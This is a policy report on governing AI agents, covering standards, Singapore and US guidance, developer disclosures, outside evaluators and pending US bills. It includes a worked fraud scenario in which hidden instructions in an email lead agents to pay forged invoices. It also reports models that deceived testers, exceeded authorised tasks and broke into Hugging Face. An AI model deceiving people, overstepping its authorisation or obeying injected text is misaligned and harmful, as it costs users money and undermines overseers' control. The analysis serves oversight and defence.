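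ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. The organisation must adopt a policy, assess the risks, choose controls, audit itself and correct its failings. An annex lists possible controls, including keeping event logs at least while a system is in use, and the organisation must justify any it leaves out. An outside firm can certify that the organisation meets the standard. The certificate covers the organisation's procedures, so a supplier could hold one and still sell an agent that deletes files without asking, provided the supplier had assessed and accepted that risk.

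### Advice written for agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched a framework specifically for AI agents in January 2026 and revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* describes the framework as one of the country's non-binding guidelines.

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) advises companies to give an agent only the tools and data it needs, and to enforce this with access controls instead of instructions in the prompt. Under the framework, each agent should have its own identity, linked to a person or department accountable for it. Employees should not be able to give an agent access that they don't have themselves, and a person should approve irreversible or high-stakes actions. People tend to over-trust a system that has worked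 well so far, and a reviewer who approves 200 payments in ten minutes and rejects none is probably not reading them. To address over-trust, IMDA also suggests monitoring how often reviewers overrule the agent and how long they take.

One of IMDA's case studies covers Dayos, a business-software company that uses an agent to handle its own IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request by how bad an error would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

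| Type of request | Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low severity, fully reversible | 60% | Password resets, access requests | Act once the user confirms; a reviewer regularly checks a sample |
| Moderate severity, partly reversible | 30% | Failed connections between programs | Diagnose the fault and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| High severity, hard to reverse | 10% | Security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing |

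This is a sensible way to decide where people should spend their time, but it depends on judging reversibility correctly. Dayos treats password resets and access requests as fully reversible. A company can cancel access it should not have granted, but if an impostor made the request, it cannot take back any files already copied.

NIST's 2026 work is about how an agent proves its identity and its authority to act. *Back to the Future*, a NIST blog post from August, warns against letting agents use employees' logins, because nobody can then tell from the records whether the person or the agent acted. It also warns against long-lived keys that open a whole service to anyone who steals them. It recommends giving each agent its own credentials, which expire quickly and cover only what the task needs.

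The same post warns against asking people to approve too much. An agent that constantly asks for permission can train its user to click "allow". Attackers already exploit this weakness by sending a user repeated login prompts until the user accepts one. One remedy under development is to have the user approve a plan for the whole task at the start.

Formal guidance is taking longer. NIST's February concept paper on agent identity drew over 600 responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), but in November the agency was still planning the project to demonstrate the controls. The concept paper also excludes external agents from untrusted sources, so the project's first phase won't help a shop decide whether to admit a customer's agent. Two related documents are further along. NIST finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens in September (NIST, 2026),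 and in November it published a draft catalogue of attacks on agents and ways to mitigate them (NIST, 2026), with comments due by 18 December.

The joint guidance from national cybersecurity agencies in Australia, the United States and partner countries is for organisations that adopt agents. Baker McKenzie summarises its advice as human oversight, least privilege, logging, monitoring and clear accountability. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (October 2026) is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents with little supervision. It recommends limiting network access to an approved list where possible, running agents on machines used for a single task, and being able to block or stop an agent quickly. It also advises developers to expect agents to frequently find and exploit weaknesses in the developers'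 security.

The October document defines a "control incident" as a significant action that nobody instructed and that breaks the operator's limits. Actions that result from an attacker's hidden text do not count, because the attacker instructed them. If an invoice agent reads a forged bill and pays a fraudster, the payment would therefore be an ordinary security incident, even though the company needs much the same permission and stop controls to contain it.

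| | Limits on permissions | Human approval | Logging | Ability to stop the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Nothing specific | Define how people oversee the system | Monitor and document | Be able to override or deactivate it |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation decides | The organisation decides | Event logs, at least during use | The organisation decides |
| IMDA | Least privilege, enforced by access controls | Before irreversible or high-stakes actions | Record actions and decisions | Procedures for taking agents offline |
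| NIST's work on agent identity | Narrow credentials that expire quickly | Useful, but not for every request | Link each action to an agent and a person | How best to revoke credentials is still an open question |
| Cybersecurity agencies | Least privilege; approved network connections | Human oversight | Logs and monitoring | Quick ways to block or terminate agents |

The documents on AI agents all recommend least privilege. Companies can follow both IMDA's advice on approvals and NIST's warning if they require approval only for the few irreversible actions.

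### How voluntary rules gain force

A contract is the simplest way to make a voluntary rule binding. The retailer whose IT firm runs its database could require the firm to follow IMDA's framework, and sue if the firm gives the agent full administrator rights anyway. Large customers can also impose limits themselves. By default, the drug company MSD, another of IMDA's case studies, confines the agents in its suppliers' software to that software, so they cannot act across MSD's other systems.

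Governments can also use their purchasing to encourage suppliers to follow voluntary frameworks. *Governance & Regulation* describes NIST's framework as a de facto reference for US federal procurement, so a supplier that wants government work has a reason to follow it.

Insurers can refuse to cover companies that lack certain safeguards, or cancel a policy if the customer falsely claimed to have them. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked a federal court in Illinois to cancel a cyber policy because the customer, International Control Services, had misreported its use of multi-factor authentication. The customer agreed to the cancellation. A company would run the same risk if it told its insurer that a person approves every deletion when its AI agent could delete files without approval.

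Courts may treat official guidance as evidence of reasonable care, and following common practice is not always enough to show such care. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an appeals court held the owner of two tugboats liable for losing their cargo in a storm because the boats had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though many other tugs had none either. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt an available precaution. By the same reasoning, a company that carelessly granted permissions to an AI system could not defend itself merely by showing that its competitors were just as careless.

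Some laws refer to voluntary frameworks. A Texas law in force since January 2026 gives companies a defence if they discover a violation through internal review and substantially comply with NIST's generative AI supplement or a similar framework. California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain how their safety policies take account of national and international standards. In the EU, companies that follow a formally adopted standard can rely on a presumption of compliance.

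Citing a vague framework in a statute does not make the framework more precise. A company could plausibly follow NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework while giving its AI agent almost any set of permissions, as long as it documented its reasons. A contract that bars the agent from accessing backups is much easier to enforce.

### What developers disclose

Staufer and colleagues recorded 45 kinds of information about each of the 30 agents in their index, as of the end of 2025. They used public documents, websites and demonstrations but did not test how the agents behaved. Developers had four weeks to correct their entries, but only 23% responded and four gave substantive comments.

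Eight of the 45 fields concern safety, evaluation and social impact, which makes 240 entries for the 30 agents. The researchers found no public information for 135 of these entries. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight fields, while the agents from Manus and Moonshot AI each had information in only one. The researchers found no internal safety results for 25 agents, and found documented outside testing for only three.

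Controls over running agents also varied. Some coding agents asked before editing files or running commands, while several browser agents asked only before risky steps such as logging in or paying. Two browser agents offered no way to step in during a task. The researchers found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the agents, but none for four that could act autonomously. Some business platforms could only stop all agents at once, so a company with a faulty invoice agent might have to shut down its customer-service agent too. Twelve agents either had no usage monitoring or only notified users when they reached a limit.

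These figures show that a buyer often could not find out whether an agent was safe. They do not show that the agents were unsafe, since a safeguard can exist without public documentation. Business platforms were the least open about safety, yet most of the 30 agents listed security or compliance certificates, presumably because corporate customers ask for them. Half of the agents referred to a developer's safety framework, but only four had a safety report on the agent itself. The others at best had reports on the underlying model, which cannot show how the model behaves with a particular set of tools.

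### A dropped promise and a shelved model

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy commits the company to having matching protections in place before it releases a model that crosses a certain capability threshold. Anthropic had also promised to pause if its protections fell behind, whatever its competitors did, but it dropped that promise in February 2026, when version 3.0 of the policy took effect. In November the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", partly for this reason, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*.

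California's SB 53 was already in force in February, but it would not have prevented the change, because it lets large developers revise their policies openly.

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* quotes the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The problems reportedly included deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks. The second problem is particularly serious for anyone who connects a model to their accounts, because permissions cannot stop an agent from misusing access it needs for its work.

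The decision shows that an internal standard can stop a release, but OpenAI also had other reasons to keep this one. Businesses would hesitate to buy an agent that exceeds its instructions, and regulators were already investigating the company after its models had broken into Hugging Face. The delay was also short, since OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Anthropic's promise would have been far harder to keep, because a company that pauses alone may lose customers and researchers to competitors that carry on. Nobody outside Anthropic could enforce that promise. A developer's commitment is most reliable when breaking it would hurt the developer more than keeping it, or when a customer, court or regulator can enforce it.

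### Outside evaluators

No one can enforce a company's commitment without knowing that the company has broken it. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend working with independent evaluators, and in late 2026 both companies gave some evaluators much closer access.

In October, Anthropic gave six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, access similar to that of Anthropic employees. In *An update on independent evaluators*, the company compares them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential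 information and request delays.

These evaluators can see far more than researchers who rely on public documents, but comparing them to bank examiners makes the oversight of Anthropic look stronger than it is. A bank cannot send its examiners away, and the agency they report to can restrict its business. METR needs Anthropic's consent for access and cannot stop a release.

Delays are a bigger problem for customers than redactions. If an evaluator finds that a model often goes beyond its authorised tasks, a hospital that has connected the model to patient records needs to know at once.

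## Tracing one AI agent through the rules: what remains uncovered

Suppose a furniture importer with 14 employees has its head office in Lyon and a sales office in Oakland, California. It subscribes to an AI agent from a software company. The software company built the agent on another company's general-purpose model and runs it on its own servers. The agent reads the importer's shared mailbox and files, logs in to suppliers' websites to download invoices, and pays any invoice of up to €2,000 without asking for approval. It passes shipping tasks to a freight company's agent.

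| Step | Main rules | Who owes the duty | Who checks before harm occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer releases the model | EU duties on general-purpose models; SB 53, if the model and developer are large enough | The model developer | The developer, sometimes with outside evaluators; the AI Office may test the model but does not have to approve it |
| The software company sells the agent | AI Act disclosure duties; perhaps the Cyber Resilience Act from December 2027 | The software company | Nobody outside the company, because paying invoices is not a high-risk use |
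| The agent reads the mailbox and files | GDPR | The importer as controller, the software company as processor | The importer; the regulator only if an impact assessment leaves a high risk |
| It logs in to suppliers' sites | CFAA and CDAFA; French computer-crime law; the sites' terms | The importer, and possibly the software company, whose servers contact the sites | Each site checks the password, but often not whether software is using it |
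| It pays invoices | EU payment law in France; state commercial law in California; contracts with the banks | The importer and its banks | The bank checks the login and, in the euro area, whether the payee's name matches the account |
| It passes tasks to the freight company's agent | GDPR for personal data; the contract between the two companies | Each company for its own agent | Nobody has to test the two agents together |
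| Something goes wrong | Contract and negligence law; California's ban on blaming the AI | Whoever a court finds responsible | Nobody, because courts act afterwards |

The GDPR covers the whole shared mailbox, including messages from Californians, because the French office runs it. California's privacy act probably doesn't apply to a company this small. The sector rules that mention least privilege apply to the importer's bank but not to the importer.

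Only the suppliers and the bank check the agent from outside while it works, and they mainly check identity. EU payment law normally requires two-factor authentication for an online payment, which would involve an employee. Banks may exempt dedicated business payment systems from this requirement, and the importer uses one so that its agent can pay unattended.

Suppose a fraudster emails the freight company's agent a message with hidden instructions. That agent forwards six invoices for "customs storage", each for €1,900, and the importer's agent pays them all within a minute. The importer loses €11,400, although every payment was below its limit. The bank's name check doesn't help, because the forged invoices name the account's real holder. A monthly limit or human approval of new payees would reduce or prevent the loss, but none of the rules in the table specifically requires either.

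### Scoring how far each regime reaches

The rules are most detailed for data and models, and least detailed where the agent acts. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, found the same pattern when they compared six regimes in October. They divided an AI system into eight layers and scored each regime's reach at each layer:

- 0: no provision reaches the layer
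- 1: a provision reaches it only indirectly, or through voluntary guidance
- 2: a general duty reaches it
- 3: a specific, enforceable duty targets it

The contrast is clearest in four of the eight layers. The "agent" layer covers how an agent plans and delegates, and the "action" layer covers what it then does.

| Regime | Source data | Model | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
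| India's data-protection law | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| China's AI and data rules | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| US federal and state law | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| NIST's AI risk framework | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

Both regimes that score above zero for the agent layer are voluntary. The AI Act gets its single point for action from the deployer's general duties and the requirement for a stop button. Darapaneni and colleagues found no regime that requires authorisation for each action.

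They call a system "compliant yet ungoverned" at a layer if it satisfies every applicable rule, no rule imposes a duty specific to that layer, and the rules would neither prevent nor record some harm that could start there. Their invented example is a system that reads chest X-rays and orders follow-up tests at a clinic with no doctor on duty. It might order a test for a patient whose notes say she has declined further testing. The importer's agent meets the definition when it accepts work from the freight company's agent. It doesn't quite meet the definition when it pays, because the bank at least records the payment.

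The scores are the authors' reading of the rules and, in their words, "not a measurement". The authors explain each score, so a reader can change one and recalculate, but they report no independent scoring to show how often other lawyers would agree. An average also treats the step from 0 to 1 as equal to the step from 2 to 3, although only the second step separates a general duty from a targeted one.

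The comparison also treats the EU unevenly, because it represents the EU by the AI Act alone but India by a data-protection law. India scores 2 for retrieval, meaning what a system looks up while running, because its law limits why companies can use data and how long they can keep it. The EU scores only 1, although the GDPR has similar limits. Counting the GDPR's rules on automated decisions might also raise the EU's action score to 2, but the average for action would only rise from 0.8 to 1.0. The contrast between data and action therefore seems more reliable than any single score.

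### Permissions that add up

The importer had a good reason for each permission. The agent needs the mailbox to find invoices, the logins to download missing ones, and the bank connection to pay them. Together, these permissions may let a stranger who can get a message to the agent influence where the importer's money goes.

The GDPR limits what personal data the agent may read, suppliers decide whether to admit the agent, and the bank applies the payment limit that the importer chose. No regulator, supplier or bank has to look at the agent's full list of permissions. An impact assessment might cover much of that list, but only to judge risks to people's data and rights, and many small companies will never need to write one.

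The problem can also arise across several agents. Gardhouse and colleagues describe someone who uses one agent for scheduling, another for financial planning and a third for browsing. Even if each agent handles only the information it needs, a company that operates all three could combine that information or lose all of it in one breach.

This gap is wider for ordinary businesses than for banks, which must apply least privilege to their own systems, or for high-risk AI, whose providers will have to manage risks across the whole system. The number of permissions is a poor measure of the danger, because an agent that can read fifty calendars may be far safer than one with access to one mailbox and one bank account.

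### Responsibility for a chain of agents

After the fraud, the importer would ask why the freight company's agent forwarded the invoices. The freight company might blame the software it bought, and the supplier might blame the model. Darapaneni and colleagues find that when a deployer connects several systems, the AI Act assigns no provider to the resulting chain and requires no assessment of the combination. Financial regulation has a similar limit. Trading rules govern a firm's own algorithm, but the researchers found none that covers a firm's decision to let an agent trade through other firms' agents.

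Gardhouse and colleagues call this a "many-hands problem", in which responsibility, control and knowledge are spread so widely that nobody has a complete view. The problem also weakens incident reporting. Under the AI Act, a provider's duty to report a serious incident depends on a causal link between the incident and its system or model. That link is hard to establish when the harm came from a combination of different companies' models, tools and settings.

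The importer still bears some responsibility for its agent. It must answer for the personal data it controls, and it will probably bear the €11,400 loss unless it can recover the money from the freight company. But a company with 14 employees has little chance of finding out what happened inside the freight company's agent unless its contract gives it access to the logs.

### Checks before release and changes in use

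Suppose the importer started with a payment limit of €500 and raised it to €2,000 after three months without a mistake. The higher limit made the agent more dangerous, although neither the model nor the software had changed. No authority had to approve the new limit, and the model's developer would not have known about it.

According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the AI Act relies largely on reports that companies make before a product goes on sale. Such a report can be accurate when written and still miss the most serious risks. They give the example of German petrol stations, where pricing software colluded to raise profit margins at customers' expense. Testing one station's software before release could easily have missed this, because the harm came from several programs responding to each other.

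The law does require some later checks. Developers that follow the EU's code of practice must monitor their models after release, and the GDPR requires a company to review an impact assessment when the risk changes. But a developer's monitoring is unlikely to cover one customer's payment limit, and raising that limit may not affect anyone's personal data. Gardhouse and colleagues add that impact assessments work best when a company keeps revising them, and that they assume a fairly stable set of data uses, which an agent may not have.

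Technical safeguards can also miss gradual or repeated harm. Filters and refusals work best against a single harmful request, but each of the six invoices looked ordinary. Gardhouse and colleagues also doubt that emergency stops and rollbacks will always work. Someone must anticipate what should trigger a stop, and a rollback needs a safe earlier state to return to. The importer can switch off its agent in seconds, but that won't reverse the transfers.

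### Definitions and the engineering choices behind them

Osmond and Jego argue that legal definitions direct regulators towards the wrong features of agents. They compared eleven official, academic and corporate descriptions of agentic AI, or of AI in general where a document had no narrower term, with technical documentation from six developers. They found four recurring errors:

- Descriptions borrow words for human thought. Guidance from New South Wales, for example, says that agents "perceive, plan, reason, decide".
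- Some definitions require several agents. The EU's data-protection supervisor reserves "agentic AI" for a system that coordinates others, which would exclude a single agent with access to a bank account.
- The AI Act and NIST's framework treat autonomy as a matter of degree. Osmond and Jego see a change of structure instead, which happens when software runs a model in a loop and carries out its requests.
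- Some documents mistake stored notes for learning. In most agents the model stays fixed, and the software adds saved text to its input.

The paper warns that regulators may examine an agent's apparent reasoning and neglect the choices that determine what it can do, such as its instructions, its tool permissions, the barriers around the environment it runs in, and the code that connects the model to its tools. It argues that this would make the rules both too broad and too narrow.

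Only one of the eleven items in their sample, the AI Act, is binding legislation, so the sample is weaker evidence about law than its size suggests. One of the others is a bank's press release, and another is an academic paper. For Singapore, they used a general framework from 2020, although the country had published a framework for agents two months before their paper appeared.

Some of the technical criticism also goes too far. Degrees of autonomy do matter, because the importer can choose between approving every payment and approving none without changing the agent's basic structure. Saved notes can also change how an agent behaves even if its model stays fixed. The paper also says that the AI Act gives no clear answer when a company builds an agent around someone else's open model and connects it to a database, but a company that develops an AI system for its own use is normally that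 system's provider under the Act.

A law can limit permissions without defining an agent, as the GDPR and the EU's financial rules do. The AI Act already covers the importer's agent but does not class it as high-risk, so a better definition would not have protected the importer.

### Does existing law suffice?

Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the AI Act applies to agents but suits them poorly. They think it is based on three false assumptions: that regulators can trace a risk to one product, assess it at one moment and assign it to a fixed set of companies. The fraud against the importer contradicts all three. They also think the Act requires too little of deployers, who choose an agent's tools and permissions. Providers of high-risk systems must specify how people should oversee them, but they find no clear duty on deployers to implement complex oversight measures.

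It is also unclear which systems count as high-risk. The paper cites a 2023 study in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 AI uses. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 would help by treating a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider excludes high-risk uses throughout its instructions, contracts and terms. A disclaimer alone would not be enough if such uses were feasible and foreseeable. The Act's main duties could then apply to more general-purpose assistants, but probably not to an agent sold only to process invoices.

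Desai and Riedl are more optimistic because online trade already has ways of dealing with strangers, mistakes and fraud. An agent cannot buy anything unless the seller's systems process the order. In their example, a woman asks an agent for the best record player under $500, and it finds one for $399. The purchase goes through only if the shop and the bank accept her details. Her bank can alert her to any payment above $250, and she can dispute the charge afterwards.

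They also think AI agents can be more open with third parties than human agents. A person buying for someone else may hide who the real customer is, and the law can only impose liability afterwards. But a seller's software can refuse an order until it receives the customer's identity and the limits of the agent's authority.

Two-factor authentication would probably have held the payments until an employee looked at them, but the importer chose a payment system without it. An alert would have come too late to stop six transfers made within a minute, and a business that sends a bank transfer usually can't reverse it the way a cardholder can dispute a purchase. Desai and Riedl mostly discuss consumers who buy from established shops, where banks and marketplaces already absorb many losses.

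The two papers agree more than their conclusions suggest. Gardhouse and colleagues also want regulators to pay attention to tools, permissions and interfaces, and to use contract, tort and financial law. Their criticism of the AI Act is convincing, but it doesn't show that European law as a whole fails. Desai and Riedl show that useful controls exist, but they don't show that a small company will switch them on when nobody requires it to.

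Four kinds of evidence would help decide between them:

- **Customers' settings.** If most small companies already restrict their agents and approve unusual payments, there is less need for new duties. The index of 30 agents by Staufer and others covers what developers publish, not how customers configure the products.
- **The route agents take.** Desai and Riedl's case is strongest if agents mainly use narrow interfaces that other companies control. Stein's finding that general-purpose tools drove the growth in action tools points the other way.
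- **Recovery of losses.** Existing law works better than its critics suggest if businesses usually get their money back from banks, insurers or suppliers.
- **Causes of incidents.** If most harm comes from one careless permission, ordinary least privilege could prevent much of it. If it comes from combinations of permissions or chains of agents, someone needs a duty to examine the whole arrangement.

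Darapaneni and colleagues expect a court to face the problem before legislators do, in a liability case that depends on the record of what an agent did. One case could settle who pays, but it would not show how common such losses are. The AI Act's incident reports won't show this either, because they cover only high-risk systems and the most capable models. The importer's €11,400 would probably appear only in its bank's fraud figures, with no record that an AI agent sent it.

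## Proposed new controls and where they stand

A bill before the US Senate would require consumers' AI agents to keep auditable records of what they do. Three other proposals would let the federal government block the release of dangerous models. By early December 2026 Congress had passed none of them.

### Access for agents: the AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the AI AGENT Act on 21 July 2026 as part of a larger package of AI bills (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda*, 2026). The bill would give people the right to use an AI agent of their choice on large online platforms and would limit what the agent may do there.

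The June 2026 version of the *AI AGENT Act Discussion Draft*, from Sen. Mark Warner's office, calls software that deals with platforms for a user a "custodial user agent". The user must expressly authorise it to deal with a platform in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner". The draft covered social media, e-commerce, personal finance and AI platforms with more than 50 million US users a month, according to FindKnowDo's *Senator Warner Circulates Draft Bill on AI Agents*.

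The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) analyses the bill as introduced. Under it, a purchase by Ana, the bank customer who wanted a laptop, might go like this:

1. The agent's supplier registers with the FTC and certifies that it meets the act's duties.
2. Ana authorises the agent to buy from one large shop, but not to change her delivery address.
3. The agent enters the shop through an interface built for agents. The shop checks the agent's identity, its registration and the limits Ana has set.
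4. The agent places the order and records what it did.
5. Ana withdraws her authorisation, and the shop stops admitting the agent.

NIST would have to find or develop open standards for proving a user's consent, verifying an agent's identity and withdrawing its access.

The agent would owe its user duties much like those of a human representative. It would have to follow instructions, protect data, avoid self-dealing and act with ordinary care. DLA Piper (2026) notes that the agent could use personal data only as reasonably necessary for its service, which rules out advertising and profiling. According to a section-by-section summary of the June draft from the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026), the agent could not pass its authority to another agent without the user's specific consent, and no contract could waive any of these duties. The FTC could remove a supplier from the register and seek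 civil penalties.

Platforms would have to admit registered agents on "fair, reasonable, and nondiscriminatory terms" and give them access equivalent to what their own agents get. A platform could still set security conditions and shut out malicious agents, but it would have to report each refusal to the FTC, which could review the refusal.

The bill would settle part of the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, because Amazon could no longer bar all outside agents from its customers' accounts. But the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill does not address agents that control the user's own browser, as Perplexity's does. The two companies could continue their dispute over Comet even after Amazon had opened an interface for agents.

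The bill would mainly narrow the gap around chains of agents, because an agent could no longer pass its powers to another without the user knowing. It would also give Ana a record to show her bank. It does not determine who bears the loss if hidden text misleads her agent, or when an agent's order binds her. Davis Wright Tremaine illustrates the second question with a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive room than expected.

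Each authorisation would have limits, but nobody would have to judge what several of them allow together. The furniture importer in Lyon and Oakland would gain little, because the bill is aimed at consumers and the importer's suppliers have websites with far fewer than 50 million users.

### The Great American AI Act and the argument over state law

The bills on frontier models began with a compromise draft, the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published in June 2026. It would have required developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and accept outside audits. In exchange, it would have overridden state laws on frontier model development for three years.

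The draft would have displaced state laws, including rules on training, evaluation and conditions for release, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. A Q&A from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 among the laws the draft would "federalize".

There is a reasonable case for a single national rule, because a developer trains one model for the whole country, and separate reports for three states may triple the paperwork without making the model any safer. Critics objected that the draft federal framework would remove more protection than it added. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, told Roll Call (2026) that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the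 draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but thought its sweeping pre-emption made it harmful on balance.

Some conservatives opposed pre-emption too. Representative Chip Roy of Texas called it a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The Senate had already dropped the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025. A committee had tried to tie it to broadband funding, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*.

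Seven weeks later Obernolte and Trahan introduced the core of the draft as the FRONTIER Act, with narrower pre-emption. The bill would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, but generally left states free to regulate how people deploy and use AI, according to the think tank Foundation for American Innovation. Bullock now called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". The evaluation group AVERI wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. *What They're Saying*, from Trahan's office, collects both comments. AVERI's concern was that the bill gave developers a year to publish frameworks that California already required.

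After the summer's intrusions, pressure grew for a federal minimum that states could exceed. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), with groups as different as Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, asked the Senate for such a minimum, along with binding standards and mandatory independent audits. In October, someone leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might even make a dangerous release harder to prevent.

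By December there were three main proposals, and none would pre-empt stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call this a remarkable shift. It may also weaken support for a federal law, because pre-emption was what the industry and many Republicans stood to gain from one. Obernolte has not joined Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, though Trahan says they are still talking.

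### FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI compared

The table follows the comparison by Hashim and colleagues. Details marked "July text" come from the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the version before Trahan's revision. A dash means their comparison gives no detail on that point.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Sen. Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Reps. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
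| Regulator | A new one in the Commerce Department | A new one in the Commerce Department | A new one in the Commerce Department; the testing center CAISI can set some limits |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Power to block release | Yes, for dangerous models | Yes; an advanced model needs approval before release | Yes, if a model seems unacceptably dangerous |
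| Internal deployment | July text: the developer explains how it decides on internal use | — | Government tests beforehand |
| Liability | — | — | Developers answer for unintended actions of their models against third parties |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |
| Start date | July text: frameworks due a year after enactment | — | Emergency orders almost at once; most other measures after 18 months |

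The July text of the FRONTIER Act shows how verification by private organisations might work. It sorts developers by their revenue and spending on AI over three years. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, would have to publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year to check that it follows the framework. For a "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending, a licensed organisation would also assess whether the safeguards are good enough.

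SB 53 mostly requires a company to keep its own promises. The July text went further, because the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for the frameworks within 180 days and the licensed organisation would judge the frameworks' substance. A model's expected benefits would have to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. This test would be very hard to apply because nobody can reliably estimate either side. For example, a verifier might have to weigh faster drug discovery against a one-in-10,000 chance of helping someone make a pathogen.

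The July text also treated any loss of control over a frontier model as a reportable incident, even if nobody was hurt. So developers would probably have had to report break-ins like those of summer 2026, which SB 53 arguably does not require.

The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act amounts to a licensing system. Hashim and colleagues write that it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. However, developers can lawfully decline the current reviews, and the MONITOR Act would make review mandatory.

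The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. (Warner has a separate bill with the same short name, on sexual images made with AI.) Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes civil penalties and emergency powers to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The draft text, which followed on 2 December, would let CAISI require developers to keep to limits on "the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into building a model, and to maintain a set level of human oversight. CAISI could, for example, forbid a company from letting AI agents run its research without people. A milder proposal, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would only have CAISI track how far AI systems do AI research by themselves, according to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides.

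### What the frontier bills would leave uncovered

All three proposals would reduce developers' freedom to decide alone whether a model is safe to release, but they would do little about what happens after release. The bills regulate developers and don't cover a customer that connects the model to a mailbox and a bank account. A government evaluator might approve the model inside the importer's agent, but would never learn that the importer had raised the agent's payment limit.

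SAFE AI's liability rule could matter more to the importer than any of the testing. If developers have to pay for their models' unintended actions against outsiders, Hugging Face would have a much easier claim against OpenAI, and the retailer whose database an agent deleted might have one against the model maker. Much would depend on whether a court reads "unintended" to include harm that a customer's careless permissions made possible. A House Democrat proposed a separate draft in October to make it easier to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

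The July intrusions happened during testing, so a rule requiring tests before deployment would not by itself have stopped them. In August, Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a sponsor of the original FRONTIER Act, wanted to add language on containing models. Warner's Secure AI Development Act addresses the problem most directly by requiring a secure environment for testing the most advanced models before deployment. Its incident-reporting system, modelled on the one for aviation, would be voluntary.

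### Cost, capacity and speed

Opponents of such laws often argue that they entrench large companies, which can afford lawyers and auditors. FRONTIER's sponsors responded by exempting most developers from its heavier duties. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, said the July bill focused on a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). This response is convincing for a bill that starts at $1 billion of spending. It is less convincing for the AI AGENT Act, under which a start-up selling a shopping agent would have to register and keep auditable records. The June draft even counted some users who run their own agents as providers. But the same bill would also stop large platforms from reserving access for their own agents, which helps small suppliers more than any exemption.

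Opening platforms to agents also creates a security risk. Davis Wright Tremaine asks how far a mandatory interface would give attackers another way in. To address this, the bill would require registered agents to meet security requirements and let platforms expel those that don't.

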